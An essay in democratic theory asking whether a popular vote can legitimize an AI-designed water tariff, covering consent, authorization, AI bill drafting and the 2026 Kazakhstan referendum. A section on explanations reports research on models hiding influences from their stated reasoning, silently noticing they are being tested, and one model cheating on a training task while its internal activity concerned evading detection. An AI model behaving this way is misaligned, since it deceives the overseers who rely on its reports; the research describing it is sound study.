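# Can a Popular Vote Legitimize a Policy Designed by an Opaque AI?

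## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Voters have long approved laws that few of them could have written, from pension formulas to whole constitutions. AI systems now draft bills, and they can also design the policies themselves, such as a tax or a schedule of prices, using methods that neither the officials who adopt them nor the people who live under them can follow. If such a policy wins a popular vote, does the majority's approval give it democratic legitimacy, and who is accountable if it does harm? These are questions for democratic theory, the part of political philosophy concerned with why and how a people may govern itself. Evidence about what voters know and how they decide is relevant to both.

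Suppose a city has 400,000 registered voters. Its reservoirs are low, so the council has an AI system design a new water tariff and puts it on the ballot. Turnout is 45 percent, so 180,000 people vote, and 54 percent of them, or 97,200, vote yes. The tariff passes with the support of 24.3 percent of registered voters.

A year later, households with a dialysis machine start getting very high water bills. Home dialysis draws water steadily for hours, often overnight, and the system classifies this as a leak and charges a penalty rate. Nobody on the council intended this or voted for it, at least not under that description.

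What the voters did approve depends on the ballot text. Here are four versions of it, in order of increasing opacity, the condition in which people affected by a policy cannot find out how or why it yields its results:

1. The text is a price table that anyone can read, with reasons. One line sets a penalty rate for continuous flow at night, and a note explains that such flow usually comes from a leaking pipe.
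2. The table is just as readable, but it comes without reasons, because nobody has any. The AI system found the numbers by searching through millions of possible tariffs, and neither its operators nor the council can justify a penalty that starts at 40 liters an hour and not at 60.
3. There is no table. The text provides that a model will set each household's price from its meter readings.
4. The text is the same as in version 3, but the water company retrains the model every year on new data. On the day of the vote the model charged dialysis households the normal rate. The penalty came in with the first retraining.

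A nurse who read the table in version 1 could have foreseen the problem and raised it before the vote. The nurse could also have spotted it in version 2, where the penalty is printed, but could not have disputed the reasons for the penalty because there are none. Finding the problem in version 3 would have required testing the model, and in version 4 even a thorough test would not have revealed it.

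### Legitimacy, and what it is not

Legitimacy is the moral right of a rule-maker to make binding rules. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) treat it as a relation between those who hold a power and those subject to it, and ask what could make the power permissible when everyone involved is free and equal. They study automated decision systems, which are software that makes or helps make decisions about people. For the water tariff, the question is what could make it permissible for 97,200 voters, the council, or whoever trained the model to tell everyone else in the city what to pay.

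Legality is separate from legitimacy. If the city's charter allows such a vote and sets no minimum turnout, the tariff is lawful and a court will enforce it. But South Africa's apartheid government also ruled through properly enacted statutes, and few people now think it had a moral right to rule.

Legitimacy is also different from good policy. Suppose that an engineer at the water company, disgusted by the dialysis bills, secretly loads a fairer tariff into the billing software. Residents would be better off, but the engineer would still have had no right to set their prices. Stone and Mittelstadt think that scholars of automated decisions often treat fairness, accuracy, expertise or efficiency as if any of them amounted to a right to decide. They hold that legitimacy comes first, because anyone debating how fairly a power is used already assumes that its holder is entitled to it.

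Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a rule or rule-maker deserves acceptance. Social scientists measure it with surveys and experiments, in a tradition that goes back to Max Weber, and many of them just call it "legitimacy." The belief can be wrong, as it was when people thought Volkswagen and Enron were upstanding companies before their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect such mistakes to be especially common with automated systems, because people stop questioning what they deal with every day and calculation by machine looks objective. The code is also often a trade secret, so the public can't check it. They still think the belief matters, because those who hold power need public support to keep using it, which gives the public some leverage. But a yes vote in the invented city is at best a sign that some residents found the tariff acceptable. Establishing a right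 to impose it requires a further argument.

Theories of democracy trace that right to two sources, which the political scientist Fritz Scharpf called input and output. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' part in the decision, and output legitimacy comes from the quality of its results. The referendum gives the water tariff a claim to input legitimacy. The tariff also has some claim to output legitimacy if it saves water and keeps most bills low, but the dialysis bills weaken that claim.

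On an output theory, an institution earns legitimacy through a record of good results. A better idea alone does not confer authority, so the theory does not quite repeat the engineer's mistake. But an AI system that reliably designed excellent tariffs would have better output credentials than any council, and if those were enough, there would be no need to hold the vote. That position is a form of technocracy, the view that those with expert knowledge should rule. Anyone who thinks the vote matters must believe that legitimacy depends at least partly on input.

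The tariff may not need any fresh legitimacy, since the council could set water prices before it bought an AI system. Stone and Mittelstadt report that Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2023 that AI creates no new demand for legitimacy, because governments use it inside systems that are already coercive, or because it does not make the coercion more pervasive. They answer that the demand is new if AI creates a new relation of power, either by adding a party or by changing the power itself. Their example is COMPAS, a tool for scoring the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial in the United States. It gave a private company, Northpointe, influence over detention that had belonged to the state, and it changed how judges reached their own decisions. The answer is convincing for versions 3 and 4 of the tariff, in which whoever trains the model in effect decides what each household pays. It is much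 less convincing for version 1, in which the council proposed a table it could have written itself.

Where a new power does need a basis, Stone and Mittelstadt consider three: consent, public reason and democratic authorization. They find that consent often fails because the systems are opaque and people cannot opt out of them. Public reason, roughly the idea that power needs a justification acceptable to those under it, leaves many cases undecided. They are cautiously optimistic about democratic authorization. To authorize is to give a rule or an agent authority it did not have before, and a popular vote seems the most direct way for a people to do this. A vote on the water tariff is also a ratification, which means approval of something another party has already drafted or done. In version 1, voters ratify a finished table, and their vote also gives the table its authority, if a vote can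 give it any. In version 3 there are no finished prices to ratify, so any authority would have to pass to the model or to the people who run it.

### Who calls the vote

A referendum is a popular vote on a measure. Some constitutions require one, typically for constitutional amendments. In other cases, a government or legislature chooses to call one, as the council did with the tariff. Citizens can force the other two main kinds by collecting signatures. In a veto referendum, they challenge a law that the legislature has already passed, as Californians did in 2020 with a law to replace cash bail with risk scores. In an initiative, they propose a measure of their own. The result may be binding or advisory.

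Putting a measure to the voters is appealing partly because it can pass even if elected officials oppose it. MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* describes a proposed ballot measure that would ban certain behavior by companion chatbots outright and create liability for harm. Its supporters expected voters to approve stricter rules than the governor would accept.

Who started the vote also affects who can be asked about it afterward. The council proposed the water tariff, so residents at least know whose idea it was. If a residents' group had generated the same tariff with a chatbot and gathered signatures for it, the measure could have become law without any officeholder ever defending it.

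### How far AI drafting had gone by late 2026

In June 2023 a Brazilian councilman used ChatGPT to write a bill that Unbias the News' *Is AI becoming democracy's little helper?* calls the first drafted entirely by AI. American legislators soon disclosed more modest uses. NPR (2026) lists a 2023 New York bill on tenants' access to their rental agreements and part of a 2024 Arizona bill on political deepfakes, and notes that companies now sell software for drafting bills.

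By 2026 parliaments commonly used AI, though mostly for routine work. *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), a report by the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organization of national parliaments, gives a preliminary figure of 88 percent for the share of parliaments that report using AI. That figure covers all uses, including basic ones such as transcription, and the report adds that use is often informal and undeclared. COSAC's *45th Bi-annual Report*, a survey by the conference of EU-affairs committees in Europe's parliaments, gives a finer breakdown. Of the 30 chambers that described what they used AI for, 18 named drafting or summarizing documents, which need not be laws, and only five named analyzing legislative proposals. When asked about risks, 26 of 33 chambers named accuracy or reliability.

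The US House of Representatives has had trouble with this. Lawyers in its Office of the Legislative Counsel turn members' ideas into statutory text. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026), citing Politico, reports that congressional staff and outside groups were sending the office drafts written with Claude and ChatGPT, and that correcting these took longer than starting over. The comparison comes from one unnamed adviser to the office, and nobody seems to have counted the AI-written drafts. The strain on the office is better documented. It prepared 30,494 bills in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, nearly three times as many as members introduced, and 58 percent of its attorneys have served less than ten years.

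The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), in *美媒：AI撰写的立法提案涌入美国国会，错误百出* (2026), uses the same Politico report to describe the errors in AI-drafted bills. Drafts cite the wrong provisions or use the wrong terms. A bill that defines "State" as the fifty states may unintentionally leave out Washington, DC, and Native American reservations. The drafts are also longer, and many staff members cannot clearly explain what their own bill is for. One person familiar with the work said this was because staff no longer write the text, so they never get to know the problem, and they leave the definitions to the AI.

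A faulty definition of "State" is a version 1 error, which an experienced lawyer will find in the text. It is more worrying that the staff cannot explain their own bills, because this suggests that a measure can be opaque to its sponsor before any voter sees it. But nearly all of this evidence concerns AI that puts a legislator's idea into words. The system behind the water tariff sets the prices itself, and better proofreading would not have helped the dialysis patients.

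Some legislatures have begun to set limits on AI's role. According to Rey (2026), in *From Shadow to Institutional AI*, Chile's Chamber of Deputies requires a color-coded declaration of AI involvement on every institutional document, and a fully automated document loses its official standing however sound it is. Rey also describes a scheme from the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that works on modernizing legislatures, in which AI takes on more of the drafting but only humans ever vote or sign. This scheme relies heavily on the final human vote, as does a referendum on an AI-designed tariff, where voters take the place of legislators.

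The most ambitious attempt so far to limit AI's role in lawmaking is a constitutional amendment that Maggy Krell, a Democrat in the California Assembly, planned to introduce on December 7, 2026. "AI is not the 4th branch of government," Krell told NPR. The amendment would forbid AI to replace human decision-making in lawmaking and invalidate any law made in breach of it. Legislators could still use AI for research and analysis, and the amendment does not rule out using it to help with drafting. Krell did not explain how anyone would establish that a machine had made the decision. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that a ban of this sort needs to specify exactly what is off limits, and to whom. That is hard partly because legislators were never the sole authors of their bills. Staff write many of them, and lobbyists supply others that legislators adopt almost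 unchanged.

Krell's amendment would itself need the approval of the voters, after passing both houses by two-thirds. Krell chose an amendment over an ordinary bill for that reason, hoping to start a public conversation about the role of AI.

### Two questions in one

The dialysis patients complain that nobody had the right to impose this tariff on them, and that somebody should answer for its effects. A council that replies "the people voted for it" is trying to address both complaints, but the reply may address only one.

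The second complaint requires distinguishing accountability from responsibility. A party is accountable when it must explain its conduct to another party that can question, judge and sanction it. Responsibility concerns who caused the harm and can fairly be blamed for it. A director who joined the water company after the vote may have to explain the bills to the council, and may even lose the job over them, without having done anything wrong. A contractor who carelessly chose the training data may deserve much of the blame but have nobody to report to. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where harm occurs and no one can fairly be held responsible.

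Whether a popular vote can legitimize an opaque AI's policy is two questions. The first is whether the vote transfers legitimacy, giving the tariff, or the model that sets it, a right to bind people that it lacked before. The second is whether the vote transfers accountability, so that the voters have to answer for the results instead of the council and the company. A vote that transfers legitimacy does not necessarily transfer accountability. Elected governments have a mandate for their programs, but people still expect them to answer when the programs go wrong.

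In October 2025, California's governor signed another of Krell's bills, AB 316 (Krell's office, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). Under the bill, a defendant may not argue that an AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). A council whose tariff has won a referendum has a different excuse, that the voters are responsible. Whether that excuse is any better depends on what the vote changed.

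## The case that a majority vote is enough

The council can defend the tariff without saying anything about how the AI system works. Its argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A rule that a majority adopts in a fair vote has authority: the people subject to it have a moral duty to comply, including those who voted no.
2. A rule's authority depends on who adopted it and how, not on who drafted it.
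3. Therefore an AI-drafted rule that a majority adopts in a fair vote has the same authority as any other rule adopted that way.

If this is right, the dialysis patients are living under a bad but legitimate law, and they should campaign for its repeal like the losers of any other vote. The conclusion is only comparative, so someone who thinks popular votes never bind anybody can accept it. Anyone else who rejects it has to dispute a premise or show that a vote on this kind of tariff can't be fair.

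### Why a majority can bind the minority

In the invented city, 82,800 people voted against the tariff and another 220,000 did not vote. Proceduralists hold that a decision gets its authority from the fairness of the way people made it. Their explanation of why these residents should comply with a rule they never accepted begins with disagreement. Residents want different tariffs, discussion will not get them to agree, and the city can run only one. If the mayor's opinion settled the matter, one resident would rule the rest. Counting every opinion equally still leaves the losers with a tariff they dislike, but it does not subordinate them to anyone. The philosopher Niko Kolodny defends a view of this kind, and Stone and Mittelstadt build their case for democratic authorization on it. They accept that people who live together will always constrain one another. They object to unequal power,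 and giving everyone equal influence over the decision removes that inequality.

A mathematical argument also supports deciding by simple majority. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, it is the only voting method that meets four conditions. The method must give a result for every possible set of ballots, with ties allowed. It must treat all voters alike, so that swapping two people's ballots changes nothing. It must treat both options alike, which rules out a two-thirds requirement because that favors whatever is already in force. Finally, if an option is ahead or tied and a voter moves toward it, that option must win. The theorem applies regardless of who chose the two options, and it does not explain why anyone should obey the result.

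In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano tries to explain why people have a duty to comply even with mistaken laws. He starts from the principle that a just society advances the interests of all its members equally. People disagree about what this requires, make mistakes, and tend to misread the interests of people unlike themselves. So if one group imposes its own idea of equal treatment, however sincerely, everyone else has trouble telling it from favoritism. Christiano concludes that people have a fundamental interest both in being treated as equals and in being able to see that they are. A person of normal abilities should be able to confirm this with reasonable effort. Equal votes meet that standard, since a nurse can check that the mayor's ballot counts only once. A resident who ignores a tariff that voters approved because it is foolish puts one person's judgment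 above everyone else's, so the duty to comply applies even when the law is mistaken.

Christiano argues that a majority cannot use this authority to take away people's basic rights to take part in democracy, their personal liberty or a social minimum. A tariff that makes home dialysis unaffordable may well deny patients that minimum, and then no vote could answer their complaint in any of the four versions.

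Christiano also treats administration differently from lawmaking, holding that agencies have authority only when they carry out the democratic lawmaker's aims. In versions 3 and 4 of the tariff, the vote is the lawmaking and the model's daily pricing is administration. Residents can see that their ballots counted equally, but they can't tell from that whether the model is doing what they voted for. Christiano's worry about undetectable favoritism applies to the prices too.

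### Whether it matters who drafted the rule

Premise 2 is much older than AI. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau wanted an exceptionally wise lawgiver to draft a people's laws, and noted that many Greek cities had given the job to foreigners. But this lawgiver could not make law, and the draft would bind nobody until the people had freely voted for it.

Legislative staff and lobbyists draft many modern bills. A 2019 investigation by USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity found that, over eight years, American state legislators introduced more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model texts written by interest groups. More than 2,100 became law. In 2025 California voters approved Proposition 50, which adopted a congressional map drawn by a consultant. People complain about this sort of influence, often with good reason, but they rarely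 conclude that the resulting laws are not binding.

A 2023 Brazilian bill drafted by ChatGPT is a good test of the premise because those who voted for it did not know that ChatGPT had written it. Ramiro Rosário, a councilman in Porto Alegre, gave ChatGPT a 49-word prompt asking for an ordinance to stop the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. By Rosário's account, the draft went beyond his request by giving the city 30 days to replace a meter and waiving the household's water bill if the city missed the deadline. He submitted it unchanged. The 36-member council passed it unanimously in October, and Rosário revealed its origin only after it had taken effect in November. The council's president first called this a dangerous precedent but later concluded that such drafting would become a trend.

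It is hard to see why the ordinance would have less authority than one Rosário had written himself. The councillors could read every line, including the deadline and the waiver, and the text meant the same whoever had written it. They could have amended it and could still repeal it. But the text was readable, like version 1 of the tariff, so the case shows that machine authorship does no harm by itself. It does not test the effect of opacity. The councillors were also representatives, who have staff, debate one another's bills and face reelection, while voters in a referendum can only accept or reject a proposal.

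A better objection to premise 2 is about who makes the choices in a law, regardless of who drafts it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance*, Zamboni (2026) separates two jobs of a legislature. The first is to gather, compare and communicate knowledge. The second is legislative judgment, which means deciding the future direction of the law, balancing competing interests, justifying the choice in public and taking responsibility for it. Zamboni thinks AI can help a great deal with the first job but should not do the second, or become the source of a law's democratic legitimacy. One reason is that AI depends on information about the past, whereas legislation creates a future that may be different.

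The leak penalty in version 2 of the tariff involves a judgment of this kind. A threshold of 40 liters an hour catches more leaks than one of 60, but it also penalizes more households that have no leak. Somebody should have weighed these effects against each other, but the threshold came from the search and nobody did.

A defender of the vote can reply that the voters made the judgment when they said yes, and that voters never have to justify themselves. That is true, and the secret ballot protects them from having to. But in an ordinary referendum somebody, usually the sponsor, offers reasons that voters can accept or reject, and in version 2 the sponsor has none. So premise 2 seems right about the drafter's identity, but it should also require that some person be able to take over the drafter's choices and defend them. Rosário could do that for the 30-day deadline, but the council can't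 do it for the 40 liters.

### Consent, authorization and ratification

Premise 1 is that a vote gives a rule authority, but it leaves open how. Defenders of popular votes often speak as if the people had consented to the policy, appointed someone to make it, or approved a finished piece of work. These are different acts that fail under different conditions.

Consent is the most demanding. Stone and Mittelstadt require it to be informed, so that the person knows enough to reach a well-considered decision, and voluntary, so that the person has a reasonable alternative. Besides information about the software, people may need to know what data trained it and what results they can expect for themselves. Even in version 1, at most the 97,200 people who voted yes have consented, and the others cannot get their water elsewhere. John Locke tried to solve this problem by arguing that whoever joins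 a political society agrees to be bound by its majority. If so, that earlier agreement binds the minority, and the vote on the tariff is not itself an act of consent. The philosopher Cristina Lafont also objects that free consent can still be blind, meaning given without understanding.

In authorization, voters give an agent power to act for them in the future, without knowing every act in advance. Stone and Mittelstadt's example is insurance, where the law sets capital requirements and forbids discrimination, and insurers set each customer's premium within those limits. Nobody thinks parliament should vote on premiums. Version 3 could work similarly, with voters setting limits and leaving the pricing to a model. But its text contains no limits, so it requires much more trust than insurance law does. It is also unclear who the agent would be. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American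 Law Institute's 2006 summary of US law on acting for others, a computer program is an instrument of the person who uses it, not an agent. On that view, version 3 gives power to the water company.

According to one traditional argument, the vote is essential. Locke held that the people delegate power to legislators, who cannot pass it on to anyone else. Trueblood (2024), in *Referendums as Representative Democracy*, quotes a modern version from the political scientist Vernon Bogdanor, who says that voters entrust members of parliament with legislative power but give them no authority to transfer it. Transferring it requires a specific mandate, "that is, a referendum." If letting a model set prices amounts to such a transfer, the council needed the voters' approval.

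Trueblood rejects the argument because the people can be the ultimate source of authority even if there are no decisions that only they may make. Even on the most fundamental questions, Trueblood argues, a referendum gives direction to representatives. On this account, the city's voters told the council what they wanted and the council remained in charge of the tariff, so "the people voted for it" is a weak excuse.

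Ratification is the approval of something already done, and agency law sets out its conditions in detail. Suppose a company's buyer orders a set of pumps without permission. If the company ratifies the order, it is bound as if it had authorized the buyer from the start. It must ratify the whole order or none of it. Under section 4.06 of the Restatement, a ratification does not bind someone who was unaware of material facts, for instance that the pumps were second-hand. The official comments make an exception for a company that knew it lacked some of the facts and approved anyway, because it accepted the risk.

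Applied to the tariff, the rule binds voters more firmly to the more openly opaque proposal, which is slightly strange. In version 2, the voters might not be bound if the council hid the fact that nobody could justify the numbers. In version 3, they know they haven't seen the prices, so they have accepted the risk. The Porto Alegre councillors would also have an argument that they were not bound. Rosário told the Associated Press that the proposal would never have reached a vote if its origin had been known, which suggests that the origin was material to them, even if it should not have been.

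But an electorate is not much like a company. It is hard enough to establish what a company knew, and 97,200 yes voters have no common mind. The tariff would have lost if 7,201 of them had switched sides. Perhaps that many would have switched if they had heard about dialysis, but nobody can find out because the ballot was secret. A company that ratifies binds only itself, whereas the voters bind people who voted no or stayed at home. And if ignorance of a material fact canceled a vote, hardly any law would be safe. Democracies therefore have rules about what voters must be able to find out, such as publication of the text and time to discuss it, rather than tests of what voters knew.

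The table applies each model to the four versions.

| What the ballot offers | Consent | Authorization | Ratification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Price table with reasons | Yes voters who read it; nobody else | Hardly needed, since the prices are fixed | Works: voters could learn the facts |
| 2. Price table without reasons | Yes voters know what they will pay, but not why | Hardly needed | Works if voters knew that nobody could give reasons |
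| 3. A model sets the prices | Uninformed | Could work, with limits and a named agent | Covers the method, since there are no prices yet |
| 4. The model is retrained yearly | Uninformed, and soon out of date | Could work, if the limits also bind later models | Covers the first model at most |

No single model supports the council's argument for all four versions. Ratification suits a finished table, but a policy that keeps changing needs authorization with limits, and the text of versions 3 and 4 does not contain those limits.

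A city could also hold more than one vote. The legal scholars Albert and Frazier, who have advised constitution-makers in several countries, write that AI could now draft a constitution for any country. They see constitution-making as a series of steps that call for different degrees of popular participation, and they think AI could properly do some of these steps, with people or on its own. They write that most people's first reaction is that AI shouldn't draft a constitution, but they think this reaction treats constitution-making as a single act.

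Thailand is replacing its constitution in similar steps, through three referendums, according to *Tracking Constitutional Change* (2026) from International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that supports democracy. Voters agreed in February 2026 that drafting should begin. They still have to approve the framework and principles for drafting, and later the completed text. A city that copied this would ask residents whether to let an AI system design the tariff, then what goals and limits it must respect, and finally whether to adopt the result. A limit such as "no household pays more because of medical equipment" belongs in the second vote, and it would also apply to every retrained model. This approach is slow, and Thailand's remaining steps could take two more years.

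### How much "fair" has to mean

The argument assumes a fair vote, and a large majority is no substitute for one. On March 15, 2026, Kazakhstan adopted a new constitution by referendum. International IDEA's *Kazakhstan* (2026) gives the official result as 87.2 percent in favor on a turnout of 73.1 percent. By those figures, about 64 percent of registered voters supported it, compared with 24.3 percent for the water tariff. The new constitution lets the president appoint the heads of the security services and every member of the Constitutional Court without the Senate's approval, which the old constitution required.

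AI had some part in writing the constitutional amendments, though what part is unclear. ODIHR (2026), the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), sent a team to the country in February. Members of the 130-person drafting commission told the team that they had had enough time, and credited their speed to modern communication technologies and AI. The president set up the commission in January, its first draft came out at the end of that month, and the final text followed on February 12. The amendments affected over 84 percent of the existing constitution.

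Voters in Kazakhstan then had 31 days to study the text before answering a single yes-or-no question on all of it. That is just over the absolute minimum of four weeks that the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, wants between the calling of a referendum and the vote. The Commission prefers a good deal longer.

The campaign was the bigger problem. ODIHR found no party or association openly calling for a no vote, and several officials had made statements to discourage criticism. The election commission said that explaining the substance of the constitution was not its job, and ODIHR learned that this task had gone to the coalition campaigning for yes. The authorities fined a journalist for asking on a social network whether people would take part in the referendum, a question to which six people had replied.

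State officials, however, praised the openness of the drafting, pointing to streamed sessions and about 10,000 public proposals the commission had reviewed. Experts from IPA CIS, the parliamentary assembly of a group of post-Soviet states, concluded that the country's referendum legislation met international standards. But ODIHR also faulted the legislation, because it does not guarantee both sides an equal opportunity to make their case.

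The official figures are also hard to check. ODIHR's *Kazakhstan, Referendum, 15 March 2026* (2026) describes a mission of seven experts with no plan to observe the voting or counting systematically. ODIHR and its partners did observe the parliamentary elections that August. ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) reports that official turnout differed markedly from the number of voters observers saw, and that observers gave a negative assessment to over a third of the counts they watched. These findings are from a different vote and don't prove anything about the March count, but they are a reason for caution.

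On a proceduralist view, this referendum conferred little authority, whatever the true count was. Each ballot may have had the same weight, but people could not safely try to persuade others to vote no, so influence was far from equal. Stone and Mittelstadt hold that legitimacy comes in degrees and falls as influence becomes less equal, and they allow that some procedures fall too far short to confer any. This does not count against premise 1, which concerns fair votes. The problem was also not caused by AI, since a constitution written by hand would have faced the same campaign.

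On July 7 the Constitutional Court ruled that terms served under the old constitution do not count toward the limits in the new one, so President Tokayev, whom the old constitution barred from reelection, can stand again. The new constitution's most important consequence for the presidency became certain only after voters had approved the text. This resembles version 4 of the tariff, with judges in place of a model. A free campaign might at least have warned voters, since International IDEA was reporting concerns about an extension of Tokayev's tenure before the court ruled.

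Any council can provide time and the freedom to campaign. The Venice Commission also wants voters to have balanced information well before the vote: the text itself, with either an explanatory report or material from both supporters and opponents. That information is harder to provide for an AI-designed policy. For version 2, the council could only describe the search. For version 3, without running the model, neither side could tell a household what it would pay.

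The council might answer that fairness requires only equal access to whatever information exists, and that if nobody knows the prices, nobody has an advantage. This is reasonable when both sides are equally ignorant. It fails if the water company has tested the model privately and keeps it a trade secret, because the yes campaign can then use results that its opponents cannot check. Letting opponents run the model before the vote would fix this, although in version 4 both sides would still miss the penalty.

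## What is opaque in an AI-designed policy, and why citizens are owed reasons

If opponents of the tariff could run the water company's model before the vote, they could find out what a dialysis patient would pay, but not why. People use "opacity" to mean either not knowing the result or not knowing the reasons for it, although the two problems have different remedies.

### Four things voters may not know

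Voters may be unable to find out what a rule says, what it will do, why its designer chose it, or how it will decide later cases.

In version 3, the ballot text is in plain words, but it only refers to the rule that sets a household's bill, which is inside the model. Voters can therefore understand the text without knowing the rule. Even when a rule is readable, its effects can be hard to foresee. The full table in version 1 was public, and the council still failed to foresee the dialysis bills. The same thing happens with laws that people write themselves.

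The designer's reasons can be missing even when the rule is fully public, as in version 2. Later versions raise the separate problem of predicting future bills. Anyone can work out next year's bill from a table. In version 3, the model will produce the same result from the same readings next year, so testing it today helps predict next year's bills. In version 4, the model that will set next year's prices does not exist yet, so no one can test it today.

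| Version | What the rule says | What it will do | Why the designer chose it | How it will decide later cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Table with reasons | Open | Open to anyone who knows how dialysis uses water | Open | Open |
| 2. Table without reasons | Open | The same as in version 1 | No reason exists | Open |
| 3. A model sets prices | Hidden in the model | Hidden until somebody tests the model | Hidden | Open only to testing |
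| 4. Model retrained yearly | Hidden in the model | Testable for the first model only | Hidden | Unknown to everyone |

### Where the opacity comes from

In *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell names three sources of opacity in machine-learning systems. A company or a state may keep the system secret. Most people lack the technical skill to read it. Even a skilled reader with full access may be unable to understand a model because of its scale and mathematical form. Burrell's example of the third source is a network that identifies handwritten digits without dividing the job into steps a person would recognize, such as looking for a horizontal bar or a closed oval.

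A law can end secrecy by ordering the company to publish its model. If residents lack the skill to read it, a city can hire an expert to read it for them, although they then have to trust that expert. Neither measure reduces the opacity that comes from the model's scale and form. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022) describes how these models weigh relations among enormous numbers of variables, and how their results can jump or reverse where a human analyst would expect a smooth change.

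Any of Burrell's sources of opacity could hide the dialysis penalty in version 3. Version 2 does not fit the scheme, because nobody is hiding anything and a programmer could read the search code and run it again. There was never a reason for choosing 40 liters, so no disclosure law could reveal one.

### Asking the AI for its reasons

A language model asked to explain the tariff can readily write out a "chain of thought," a series of reasoning steps that leads to an answer. The council could request one and the city could print it in the voter pamphlet, but the steps may not be faithful, meaning they may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

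In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set four conditions for a faithful explanation. Each stated step must make a difference to the answer. The answer must depend on the stated reasoning rather than on something else. The explanation must include every important cause. The reasoning should also be sound, though they apply this condition less strictly because a model may really have reasoned badly.

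Explanations often fail these tests. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found that it relied partly on a kind of memorized lookup for "something near 36 plus something near 60." When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. In another test, described in Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers put a hint about the answer in the question and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent.

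A model may mention a hint in its reasoning but leave it out of the answer that users see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that twelve open-weight models did this in 55.4 percent of the cases in which a hint had swayed them. A voter pamphlet would presumably print the answer rather than the reasoning.

Ordinary questions give a better picture than planted hints, which are an artificial test. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models by asking whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models argued for "yes" both times. The rate of such contradictions reached 13 percent in one production model but was only 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first.

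For a city, what matters most is whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this with 18 models. A model made a decision, for example whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. An observer, which was another AI, then predicted the model's decision about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

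(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, they have gained 9 of a possible 30 points, for a score of 30 percent. The scores ranged from 11 to 37 percent, so the explanations carried information. But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not intervening, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

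Models are much worse at describing how they behave in general. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models to predict their own behavior in nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer if a user objected. The models' predictions barely correlated with their behavior (0.04). The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well, at 0.28. The models also gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves.

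The two studies reach different conclusions about whether a model has any special knowledge of itself, but their tasks also differed. The explanations that helped observers were each about a particular decision, and observers used them to predict the model's decision in a case that differed in at most two features. So in version 3, an explanation of one dialysis patient's bill might help a neighbor who uses the same machine predict their own bill, but a general assurance before the vote that the model will treat medical users fairly would help very little.

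Researchers can also look inside a model instead of asking it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to turn a snapshot of its internal activity into text, and a second copy to rebuild the snapshot from that text. Training gave higher rewards for more accurate reconstructions. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but had written nothing about it. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, an account for general readers, also describes a case in which Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task and the text generated from its activity was about how to avoid detection.

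These results are impressive, and a written chain of thought would not have revealed them. But as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues, the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not a correct account of why the model acted. Such a readout might show that a model had detected medical equipment in a house without showing that the equipment raised the bill. Written reasoning may also become less informative. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), reported that OpenAI's Astra model would do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of steps.

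Most of this research concerns language models, but the system that sets water prices may not be one. The search in version 2 has no chain of thought, so any reasons a chatbot gave for the search's numbers would be invented after the fact. For version 3, the most useful method is also the simplest, which is to compare the bills the model produces from a dialysis household's meter readings with and without the overnight flow. The comparison reveals the penalty but doesn't explain why the model applies it.

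### The publicity argument

By 2026, then, a determined city could learn a good deal about what an opaque model does and rather less about why. Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari argue that the missing reasons undermine democratic legitimacy, however accurate the model is. They build on Christiano's view that people must be able to see that they are being treated as equals. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

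1. Agencies and courts have authority only if their decisions serve the aims of the democratic lawmaker.
2. The people subject to those decisions must be able to check that they do.
3. People can check this only if each decision rests on reasons that connect the law to the facts of the case (reason-giving), and only if they can obtain and understand those reasons (accessibility).
4. When a machine-learning model determines a decision, it relies on statistical similarity, and nobody can fully reconstruct how.
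5. Therefore such decisions lack democratic legitimacy.

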